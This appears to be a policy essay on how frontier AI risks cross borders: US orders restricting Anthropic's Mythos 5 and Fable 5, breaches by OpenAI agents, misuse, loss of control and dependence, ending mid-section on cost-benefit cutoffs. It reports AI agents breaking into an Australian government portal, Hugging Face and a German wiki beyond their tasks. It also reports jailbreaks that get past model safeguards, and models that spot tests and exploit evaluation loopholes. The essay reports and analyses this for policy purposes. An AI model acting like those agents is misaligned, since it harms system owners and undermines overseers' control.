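# Cross-border risks of frontier AI: who gains, who bears the risk, and what could justify it

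## What it means for one state's AI to put other states at risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the systems companies are building to surpass them. A handful of companies, mainly in the United States and China, do most of this work. The abilities that make their systems useful to programmers could also help an attacker break into a hospital network on another continent. The hospital's patients have no vote in the country where the AI company is based, and usually no dealings with the company.

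In June 2026 the United States government had to decide whether to allow two such systems from Anthropic, a company in San Francisco. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that its Mythos model was so good at finding software flaws that malicious hackers could use it to threaten critical networks around the world, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department told the company to cut off Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, from every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic complied by shutting out all its customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Cyber Security News (2026) traced the order to worries among Amazon executives and National Security Agency reviewers about jailbreaks, which are tricks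 that get a model to ignore its safeguards.

Two weeks later, the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export licence any longer, and the company made Fable 5 available worldwide again. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted, Lutnick said the government had spent the intervening time making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests.

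Experts disagreed about how dangerous the models were. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action that took Fable offline. Even if he was right, the case is instructive because one government judged a danger to be worldwide, decided alone when it had become acceptable, and named its own country's interests as the standard.

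### Harm, risk and risk imposition

An externality here is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who take no part in deciding on it. Economists usually define it by who takes part in the sale instead. *Unleashing AI for Peace* (Pan and Cheng, 2025) uses the term for a cost or benefit to a third party that neither the producer nor the consumer pays for. The difference matters for a hospital in Kenya that subscribes to an American model. The hospital is a party to the sale, but it had no part in the decision to release the model, and the risk that a stranger will use the same model to attack its records is not part of what it bought.

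An event harms people when it leaves them worse off, whether injured, robbed, or without a service they depend on. Lawyers define harm more narrowly. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, which define harm as harm to persons, property or the environment.

Risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. The Commission's definition covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The Institut de Droit International (2025), a society of international lawyers, used the same two categories for environmental damage in areas that belong to no state, and added long-term effects. Under both definitions, an activity that is unlikely to cause harm still counts if the possible harm is large enough. The Commission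 wrote for activities that do damage through their physical consequences. Lawyers can argue about whether software qualifies, but the Commission's vocabulary is useful either way.

Risk imposition means exposing someone to a chance of harm by one's own action, whether or not the harm occurs. Including cases where no harm occurs needs a defence. Suppose a driver who is late for a flight goes through a village at three times the speed limit while everyone is asleep, and hits nobody. The villagers never find out. Do they have grounds for complaint?

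The driver had to decide how to drive before anyone knew how the trip would end. Another driver with the same car and information might have killed a child on the same road. If only the death made the driving wrong, neither driver could have known in advance whether he was allowed to drive like that, and a rule that people can apply only afterwards can't help them choose.

This shows that the driving was wrong, but to show that it wronged the villagers in particular, we need the idea that people can have a claim on how others treat them even when the treatment causes no damage. If a man lets himself into a stranger's house, naps on the sofa and leaves everything as he found it, he has done no damage, yet the owner is the one entitled to object. Similarly, the driver made the villagers less safe to save himself time, and did not ask them.

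This last step is open to dispute. A risk that never leads to harm does not seem to make anyone's life worse. Even careful driving puts the villagers in some danger, and a right against all risk would forbid nearly everything. So whether exposing people to a risk is wrong depends on the size of the risk, its purpose and the position of the people who bear it. But the argument does show that a state that allows a reckless release cannot justify it by pointing out that no disaster followed.

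### Who decides, who gains and who bears the risk

Inside one country, the people who decide on a risk, the people who gain from it and the people who bear it are often roughly the same. When a town licenses a chemical plant, its residents elect the council, benefit from the taxes and jobs, and breathe the air near the plant. The overlap is never exact, because the houses nearest the plant tend to be the cheapest, so poorer residents tend to bear more of the risk. But they can still vote, sue and go to the newspapers.

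Much of this no longer applies when the risk crosses a border. In the last days of June, US officials and Anthropic decided who could use Mythos 5. The US institutions on the approved list gained first. Anyone who relied on the networks that Anthropic had described bore some of the risk that the model would leak or that an approved user would misuse it. People outside the list could not use the model for their own defence. When Fable 5 went back to customers worldwide, foreigners could share in the gains and more people could misuse the model, but the power to decide stayed with officials in Washington. Even Americans complained about how officials used that power: "No law. No process. No oversight," said Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, in a statement carried by AsiaOne.

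The International Law Commission defines the state of origin as the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out the hazardous activity. For AI, it is the state in whose territory, or under whose control, a company develops the system. Here, an exposed state is one whose population an AI system from another state could harm. The Commission's definition of cross-border harm applies whether or not the two states share a border, which suits AI because it can reach distant states over the internet.

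A country can be both a state of origin and an exposed state. The United States is the state of origin for Mythos and an exposed state for a Chinese model that anyone can download. One system can also have two states of origin, for example if engineers in California plan a training run that takes place in a data centre in the Gulf.

Anthropic and OpenAI are private companies, but the state where they operate can be held to account for what they build because it has the power to forbid it. The United States can send inspectors to San Francisco, which Australia cannot do. An earlier draft by the International Law Commission required states to use that power by ensuring that nobody carried out a hazardous activity of this kind on their territory without prior authorization, meaning government permission in whatever form the state chose. The commentary cited the Corfu Channel case, in which the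 International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. That was an early statement of what is now the duty to prevent cross-border harm.

American practice in 2026 was looser than that draft. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release, and described participation as voluntary. Yet the government had just taken two models off the market within about a day, and OpenAI limited its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration approved. A government with that much control is also making a choice when it does not restrict a model.

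The state also cannot easily claim that it didn't know about the risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced in September that the company's new model had reached the "Critical" level on its own scale of cyber danger. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

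The state of origin can really act on an open model only before its release. Pan and Cheng point out that people can run and modify open models, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, on their own hardware, where nobody can watch for misuse or enforce safeguards. After release, neither the state of origin nor any exposed state can recall the model.

### How far the comparison with pollution holds

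Pan and Cheng treat the risks of AI like factory smoke, the textbook example of a harmful externality. The smoke damages the neighbours' health, but the cost of that damage appears neither in the factory's accounts nor in the price of its goods. They propose a remedy based on carbon pricing, in which governments would tax each AI product according to its evaluated potential to help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The tax would give the developer a reason to add safeguards or restrict access. The comparison is right about the incentive, because a producer who does not pay for the damage has too little reason to prevent it, but it fails on measurement.

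Suppose there are two plants near a border. The first gives off smoke that kills ten people in the neighboring country every year. The second gives off nothing, but each year it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would kill 10,000 people there. The expected number of deaths from the second plant is also ten a year (0.001 × 10,000). The country downwind of the first plant can count hospital admissions, trace the soot to the plant, demand compensation and check the next year whether a new filter has helped.

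The country beside the second plant has about a 97% chance (0.999³⁰) of seeing no accident in thirty years, and a perfectly safe plant would produce the same record. An observer would need about 3,000 years without an accident to be 95% confident, from the record alone, that the yearly chance of an accident is below one in a thousand.

When the feared harm is a catastrophe, frontier AI resembles the second plant, but its risk is harder to estimate because its owners rebuild it every few months. One model's harmless record is weak evidence about a more capable successor. Estimates therefore have to rest on tests and expert judgement, and the developer usually knows most about both. Pan and Cheng concede that the effects on weapons risk are not fully understood and may be impossible to quantify exactly. This weakens their proposal more than they acknowledge, because it requires an agreed measure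 of how much a model adds to the chance of a catastrophe, whereas a carbon tax requires only a count of tonnes.

Smaller incidents leave a record, so investigators can count and study them. For example, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's agents hacked into websites including an Australian government portal. It is much less clear how well a count of such incidents predicts a disaster.

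Compensation is also harder. A company can pay for small, regular damage out of its revenue, so far as money can make up for a death, but a single catastrophe could cost more than everything the company owns. However, a large enough disaster would also hit the state of origin, whereas smoke on a steady west wind may never reach it. The state therefore has a selfish reason for caution, but if it counts only its own losses, that reason will be too weak whenever most of the damage would fall elsewhere.

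### Good externalities and global public goods

It is harder to remove the danger from a model that finds software flaws than to filter the soot from a steel mill, because attackers and defenders want the same ability. That shared ability also means the model can benefit people in other countries. If an American company uses Mythos 5 to find a flaw in software used around the world, and repairs it, users everywhere become safer without paying for it.

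Pan and Cheng give examples from arms control. Two US national laboratories are developing a model that looks for anomalies in data from nuclear reprocessing plants, to alert international inspectors that someone may be diverting material. Other systems could search trade records for shipments of controlled goods. Pan and Cheng argue that companies have little incentive to build such tools because nobody pays them for the security the tools give the rest of the world. They would let developers offset part of the proposed tax by contributing to this work.

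The same AI discovery can both help and endanger other countries. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that an early warning gave defenders time to move to newer standards. That benefit reaches every country. But the companies first reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. People in other countries depend on the same cryptography, and the companies' statement mentions no consultation with their governments.

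A global public good is one that people across the world can benefit from without leaving less for others (economists call this non-rivalrous) and that nobody can be shut out of (non-excludable). *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, gives a stable climate, the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war as examples. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify because the fish one fleet catches are no longer available to others. A satellite network, which economists call a club good, doesn't qualify either because its owner can refuse access.

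A frontier model is more like the satellite network, because people can be denied access to it. The order of 12 June, sent as a letter, shut out every foreign national. A low risk of an AI catastrophe, by contrast, meets both conditions for a public good. Each company or state can benefit from safety that others pay for, so each is tempted to pay too little. Blomquist and colleagues add that a powerful state may find it worthwhile to supply some of this safety alone, for its own benefit.

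The choice of term affects who seems to owe what. If the danger is an externality, the developer and the state of origin owe something to the people they expose. If safety is a global public good, everyone who benefits seems to owe a share of the cost, including the people exposed. Blomquist and colleagues warn that shared responsibility must not reduce the accountability of the leading developers and states. They are right, because people don't owe a factory owner money when he stops poisoning them, even if they might sensibly offer some to make him stop sooner.

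### The questions that follow

A state of origin could weigh its gains against the danger to others in different ways. Lutnick's phrase about US interests suggests putting its own people first, which an official in an exposed state would hardly accept. The state could instead count everyone equally. Any position between these two depends on how far a government may favour its own people.

Even if a system's total benefits exceed its total harms, that might not be enough to justify the risk to people who have a legitimate complaint despite other people's gains. Their agreement, a say in the decision or a share of the proceeds could resolve that complaint, and perhaps so could the claim that a rival would build the same system anyway.

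No world body is about to settle these matters. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Any justification will therefore come from the state of origin, and people elsewhere will want to know who can check it. In 2026 they could see little. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalized its framework for testing frontier models in August but did not publish it. The administration had also asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, but reversed the request by October, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

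CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that in December, companies that had signed a voluntary accord with the White House agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of the month. Such an auditor might establish what a company tested and found. It is less clear whether anyone could also check a government's reasons for accepting the risk and be believed in the countries that share it.

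## How the risks and the gains spread across borders

The way harm from frontier AI reaches other countries determines which of them share the risk. An AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks with little human supervision, can break into a foreign website even if no one told it to. Criminals or spies can use a model against targets abroad. A system could also escape its developer's control, AI could draw states into conflict, or a country could come to depend on a supplier that a foreign government can shut off.

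The evidence is much better for some of these channels than for others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) surveys this evidence, with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. It uses work published before December 2025, so its findings predate Mythos 5 and the agent incidents of summer 2026.

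### AI agents acting on foreign computer systems

In June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was evaluating broke into an Australian government website. The agent's task was to research medical spending. The website belongs to the agency Services Australia and publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's universal health insurance programme.

Much of what outsiders know about the timing comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It got into the Medicare portal between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Canberra time (18 June in the United States), and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the usual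 safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

OpenAI's security team had a record of the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company waited another four weeks before emailing Services Australia on 10 September, at an address where members of the public report security flaws. Staff there did not notice the email for almost 36 hours, and they confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard nine days after the email, three months after the breach. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company formally notified the government, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about the breach on 23 September.

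The agent had reached private files with general Medicare data and some of the portal's internal program files and settings. OpenAI's review found no evidence that it had opened patients' records, obtained login credentials or deleted anything. If it did none of these things, the burden fell mainly on the agency's staff, who had to investigate and repair the portal, and on the taxpayers who fund them.

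On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said the company had waited to inform people because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had learned to inform them even with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might not have found the breach without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

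The government announced on 10 November that it had accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It did not publish the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents quickly. Ministers would also consider making it a crime to fail to prevent harmful conduct by an AI model. The legislation is due in 2027. Home Affairs also ordered a stocktake of government systems by March 2027 to find weaknesses that AI agents could exploit.

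OpenAI will probably face no legal consequences in Australia. HeadTopics reported that the agent had broken no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Several Australian AI experts had called for a prosecution.

Similar incidents affected other organisations. In July, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that the models had communicated through unauthorised channels, gained internet access and reached third-party systems. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and run their own message board on it.

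*Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models* (Willison, 2026) describes two more incidents that began in outside safety tests, one involving Britain's AI Security Institute and the other involving Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular meant its test to run without internet access, but someone had set it up wrongly. The invented name of the practice target happened to match a real web address, and the model attacked the real site. Because a test in one country can damage a website in another, a finding "only in tests" is less reassuring for this channel than it sounds.

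The damage so far has been small. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach "minor", and Kwon said the breach was "not super-sophisticated". The portal was an old one, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*, so a sceptic could reasonably conclude that the lesson is to maintain old websites better. But the damage was small partly by luck, since nobody in Canberra knew enough to limit it, and the assurance that no patient's record was opened comes from the company that caused the breach.

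### Misuse for cyber and biological attack

Bengio and colleagues found that criminal groups and state-linked attackers were already using AI in their operations by the end of 2025. It is much harder to say how many attacks would have failed, or never started, without it. Ransomware attacks on industrial organisations had risen by 87% in a year, according to one threat report they reviewed, but they judged that AI's contribution to the rise in data theft and ransomware was limited and probably secondary to other causes. They concluded that AI had mostly made familiar kinds of attack faster or larger, though some attackers would probably not have acted without it.

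Tests give a clearer picture of ability. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By June 2026 Anthropic was claiming that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 uses the same underlying model with stronger safeguards. Before its release, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations together spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning a trick that unlocks a wide range of the model's cyber abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually.

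The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI was shortening the time defenders have between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation. Assumptions about cyber risk could now go out of date within months, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026). Tony Burke, Australia's home affairs minister, said the gap between discovery and exploitation had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. That is a politician's round figure, but it is consistent with the agencies' warning.

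The sceptics' best evidence comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026), which reported in April that a model often got stuck when it met a network divided into separate parts, especially where office computers were separated from the systems that run industrial equipment. It then needed help from an expert. The agency concluded that existing defences still slow AI attacks if organisations set them up properly. Many don't, and the report came out five months before OpenAI announced that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

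The evidence on biological weapons that Bengio and colleagues weighed comes mostly from tests of knowledge and from "uplift studies", in which researchers compare how well people do a task with an AI model and without one, typically with only the internet. Laws and treaties make it hard to study actual weapons work, so researchers often use harmless stand-ins, such as growing low-risk bacteria.

Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but they were small and their participants may not have been representative. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards helped substantially on stand-in tasks. In a separate test, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon.

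Bengio and colleagues also reported the sceptics' objection that knowing what to do is only part of the work. A novice still has to buy equipment, obtain regulated materials and carry out difficult procedures by hand. This is a good reason not to read the 94% as a probability. The objection is less reassuring for an exposed state, because a contagious disease can spread to countries the attacker never thought about. The International Law Commission's definition of risk fits this case well because it includes a low probability of disastrous harm.

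### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. They concluded that the systems they assessed lacked the abilities this would require but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This weakens all the other evidence in this area, because a model that behaves differently under test can pass even if it is unsafe.

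By this definition, the incidents of 2026 were not a loss of control, because OpenAI could still stop its models. But the company took almost eight weeks to record what its agent had done in Canberra. A developer can't correct behaviour it hasn't noticed, and such a delay would matter much more if the system were trying to avoid correction.

The rest of the case is an argument that systems will keep getting better at long tasks, that developers do not know how to control which goals a system pursues, and that a capable system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist shutdown. Some prominent people take this argument seriously. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report, told the United Nations Security Council in September that the dangers were "real and imminent". At the same meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all of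 humanity, according to The Business Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

Sceptics can point out that the Medicare agent was looking for answers to the question it had been given, and that OpenAI found no sign that it had tried to keep its access. Taking a forbidden shortcut requires far less ability than surviving indefinitely against the efforts of a company and a government. An executive who warns that his product might be dangerous is also advertising its power. These are reasons against treating each incident as a small version of the catastrophe, but we can't use them to predict how quickly AI will gain the abilities it still lacks.

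### Conflict between states

Bengio and colleagues found that state-linked hackers use AI, but the larger danger is that AI could help start or worsen a conflict between governments. Researchers can measure very little of this danger, because they can test whether a model finds software flaws but not how a frightened government will interpret an intrusion.

AI risks could spread across borders by mistake. Suppose an agent from a Chinese laboratory enters an American military supplier's network during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent is only looking for answers to a test question, and the laboratory won't find out for two months. American officials see an intrusion from a Chinese source and have to decide what it means. If the Chinese government says it knew nothing about the intrusion, it may be telling the truth, but American officials have little reason to believe it. An American agent could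 cause the same problem in China.

A government that expected AI to give a rival a lasting military advantage might also sabotage the rival's data centres before that happened, and the rival might retaliate. This argument depends on how governments see the race, and on whether the expected advantage is real. People in countries that build no frontier AI could still lose trade, energy supplies or their lives in a resulting conflict.

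States have hacked each other for decades without going to war over it, which supports the sceptics. The Medicare breach led to an inquiry and a plan for a regulator. However, it was a minor intrusion by an ally's company, which eventually admitted it, so we can infer little from it about what rivals would do.

The Security Council meeting did not settle how governments would handle such a case. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer cooperation across borders, including on emergency response. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed a global regulatory scheme and said bodies like the Council should share practices that help countries build their own capacity.

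### Dependence on a foreign supplier

The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case so far of a government cutting foreigners off from frontier AI. Anthropic confirmed on 12 June that the order banned access by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. The order came three days after the models were released. Anthropic shut out its American customers too because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It said Fable 5 was deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

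The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tested weaker models, and several found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But if it is correct, foreigners lost a useful tool for 18 days while attackers kept the ability that had worried Washington.

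Americans also regained access first. Four days after the government approved the first US organisations for Mythos 5, Anthropic was still working with officials on access for international partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. As worded, the original order had even covered the British officials who helped to test the model's safeguards.

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI. The order and the limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left AI companies with rules that Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described as ad hoc. Such rules make it harder for a foreign hospital to decide whether to build its systems on an American model.

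One response is to build data centres at home. OpenAI and an Australian company, NEXTDC, plan a large one in Sydney, which OpenAI says would give Australia "sovereign compute capacity". This would help if a cable were cut or a foreign court seized a server, but not against another order like the one of 12 June, which was based on users' nationality. Under such an order, Australians could lose access to an American model even if it ran in Sydney. Australia could run an open model there instead, if its contract with the data centre allowed it.

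Dependence could also give companies political influence. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that copyright law would have to change to encourage investment in data centres and model training in Australia. Australian security agencies wanted the companies to train models there so that the government would gain "access and influence". The government still refused to exempt the companies from copyright law, which suggests that their influence has limits.

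There are other reasons to doubt that the dependence is severe. Australia's Department of Home Affairs told government agencies that they did not need the most advanced models to stay protected and should first fix basic security measures they had neglected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. Users can also change suppliers. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Hugging Face is an American company, whereas a smaller country that switched would still rely on a foreign supplier, though having two to choose from is better than having one.

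### Who gains

Few organisations can afford to build frontier AI. Bengio and colleagues estimated that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and companies have announced data centre investments worth hundreds of billions. Even OpenAI's review of past incidents, which was clean-up work, occupied about 7,000 specialised chips and cost more than US$500,000 a day.

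These companies receive the money from foreign customers and pay part of it to their home governments as tax. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian company, agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 employees in 56 countries. It presumably expects to gain more from the work than it pays for the subscriptions. So foreigners gain too, but the American government can end the service.

AI use is spread more widely than ownership, but still very unevenly. By the time of the safety report, at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10%. In Australia, about half of adults use ChatGPT, according to Healthdirect Australia, a public health information service.

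A hospital in a country where 5% of people use AI gets little of the direct benefit, which depends on whether its staff and patients can use AI well. But its risk depends on what software it uses, so an attacker with a frontier model can threaten it just as easily as hospitals elsewhere that run the same software.

Some benefits reach people who never use AI. The Australian Cyber Security Centre noted that Claude Mythos had found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release of its Firefox browser. In October, security researchers abroad used AI to find serious flaws in a popular programming language, and Australian officials took several government websites offline for repairs. Users lost access for a while, but the repairs made the sites safer.

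Medical research could produce larger benefits. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI can speed up drug discovery and improve diagnosis, though they described much of this as potential. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, for example, designs new proteins. Many AI-made designs fail in the laboratory, but researchers can test them much faster than they could produce designs by hand. A drug from this work could help patients in every country who can afford it.

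Most AI tools for biology and many general-purpose systems are open models. Bengio and colleagues noted that open models are especially useful to people with fewer resources. A university in Nairobi can adapt such a model without asking the US government for permission. An attacker can do the same, so releasing a model openly spreads both the benefits and the risk of misuse more widely.

People can use AI a great deal and still dislike its balance of risks and gains. A JWS Research survey in August, before Albanese told the public about Medicare, found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

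### Who can withstand the harm

The same attack does more damage in a country that is slow to notice it or can't afford to recover. Australia is fairly well prepared. Marles said in November that its cybersecurity agencies were among the best in the world. The government promised an extra A$89.3 million over four years in its latest cyber strategy, according to Tony Burke's *Securing Our Future*. OpenAI's review of its own agents' behaviour costs A$717,000 a day and would use up that sum in about 125 days, though the comparison is rough because the A$89.3 million comes on top of existing spending.

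Even so, Australia learned about the breach only because OpenAI chose to report it. A poorer country with fewer specialists would be even less likely to discover such a breach. Its prime minister might not get a meeting with Sam Altman, and its government might struggle to check OpenAI's account of the breach.

Laws on reporting incidents also differ across borders. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must report serious incidents involving the riskiest general-purpose models within 15 days, and the gravest within two. The European Commission confirmed in September that it had received OpenAI's report on the German wiki, but would not say when. Australia had no such rule. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament that they could currently choose whether to notify anyone, and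 both said they would welcome a legal duty. Fortune reported that no American legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents either.

OpenAI has said that the AI industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour by its systems, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, said in SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* that Australians were relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening. A large market like the European Union can make disclosure a condition of doing business, but a small country that tried this might lose access to the service.

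For each channel, the table shows the evidence, who bears the risk, and who gains from the activity that creates it. Misuse has two rows because the evidence for cyberattacks and biological attacks differs so much.

| Channel | Evidence by December 2026 | Who bears the risk | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents on foreign systems | Real breaches, some during safety tests; little known damage | Owners of websites and people whose data they hold | Developers and users of more capable agents |
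| Misuse for cyberattack | Real use by criminals and state-linked groups; strong test results; AI's share of the damage unclear | Organisations with weak defences and the people who rely on them | Developers, defenders with access, users of repaired software |
| Misuse for biological attack | Strong results on knowledge tests; mixed results on practical stand-in tasks | Potentially everyone, especially where health care is weak | Developers, medical researchers, future patients |
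| Loss of control | Warning signs in tests and incidents; the full scenario rests on argument | Everyone, including people in the state of origin | Developers and users of more autonomous systems |
| Conflict between states | AI use by state-linked hackers; escalation rests on argument | People in the rival states and in countries that trade with them | A state that gains an advantage without provoking a conflict |
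| Economic or political dependence | The 18-day loss of Fable 5; long-term effects uncertain | Foreign users and governments without a good substitute | Developers, the state of origin, and foreign users while access lasts |

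## Weighing gains and losses that fall on different countries

A government deciding whether to allow a new AI system could add up what people stand to gain and lose. The result depends on how likely a disaster is, but it can depend just as much on whose gains and losses the government includes.

### The highest risk worth taking

Suppose a government must either allow a project or stop it for good. If it allows the project, there is a probability p of a catastrophe, in which people lose an amount L. If there is no catastrophe, they gain an amount G, after subtracting smaller harms such as the cost of repairing hacked websites. L and G are in the same unit, and both are measured relative to a world in which nobody ever builds the system.

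The expected gain is (1 − p) × G and the expected loss is p × L. The government should go ahead only if the first is larger:

(1 − p)G > pL

Adding pG to both sides gives G > p(G + L), so the condition becomes:

p < G/(G + L)

The right-hand side is the cutoff, the probability of catastrophe above which the project is no longer worth it. If the possible loss is as large as the gain, the cutoff is 50%. If the loss is 99 times the gain, it is 1%.

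The national test applies this rule to the state of origin alone, and the world test applies it to everyone, counted equally. Suppose, as an invented example, that the world gains 100 if the project goes well and loses 10,000 in a catastrophe. The state of origin gets 80 of the gain and bears 400 of the loss. The national test then allows a catastrophe risk of up to 80/480, or about 16.7%, while the world test allows up to 100/10,100, or about 1%.

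If the actual risk is 5%, the state of origin has an expected net gain of 56 (0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 400), while everyone else has an expected net loss of 461 (0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 9,600). Its government and foreign governments would therefore both be honest if they told their own voters opposite things, that the project is a good bet for them or a terrible one.

The two tests differ because the state takes 80% of the gain but only 4% of the loss, roughly the American share of the world's population. If a state's share of the gain equalled its share of the loss, both tests would give the same cutoff, however selfish the government was. For a state that expected a larger share of the loss than of the gain, the national test would be stricter than the world test.

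A government can also give foreigners partial weight. With a weight of 0.1, the gain in the example is 80 + 0.1 × 20 = 82, and the loss is 400 + 0.1 × 9,600 = 1,360. The cutoff is 82/1,442, or about 5.7%.

| Foreign weight | Gain counted | Loss counted | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (national test) | 80 | 400 | 16.7% |
| 0.1 | 82 | 1,360 | 5.7% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 5,200 | 1.7% |
| 1 (world test) | 100 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

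Most of the fall in acceptable risk happens as the weight a government gives a foreigner, relative to a citizen, rises from 0 to 0.1. At 0.1, the government should accept about a third of the risk it would accept if it gave foreigners no weight.

Larger gains for foreigners raise the world cutoff, but only if the gains are new. If foreigners gained 420 instead of 20, the world would gain 500 and the cutoff would be 4.8%. If they gained 1,920, perhaps because the system produced cheap cures for common diseases, the world cutoff would match the national one at 16.7%. If the state of origin instead gave foreigners half of its gain of 80, the world would still gain 100 and the world cutoff would stay at 1%. The national cutoff would fall to 9.1% because the state would have less to gain from the gamble.

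### What weight governments give to foreigners

American officials have had to decide how much weight to give harm in other countries before, when they put a price on climate damage. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. A ton emitted by a power plant in Ohio also adds to flooding in Bangladesh, so officials have to decide whether to include that flooding in the estimate.

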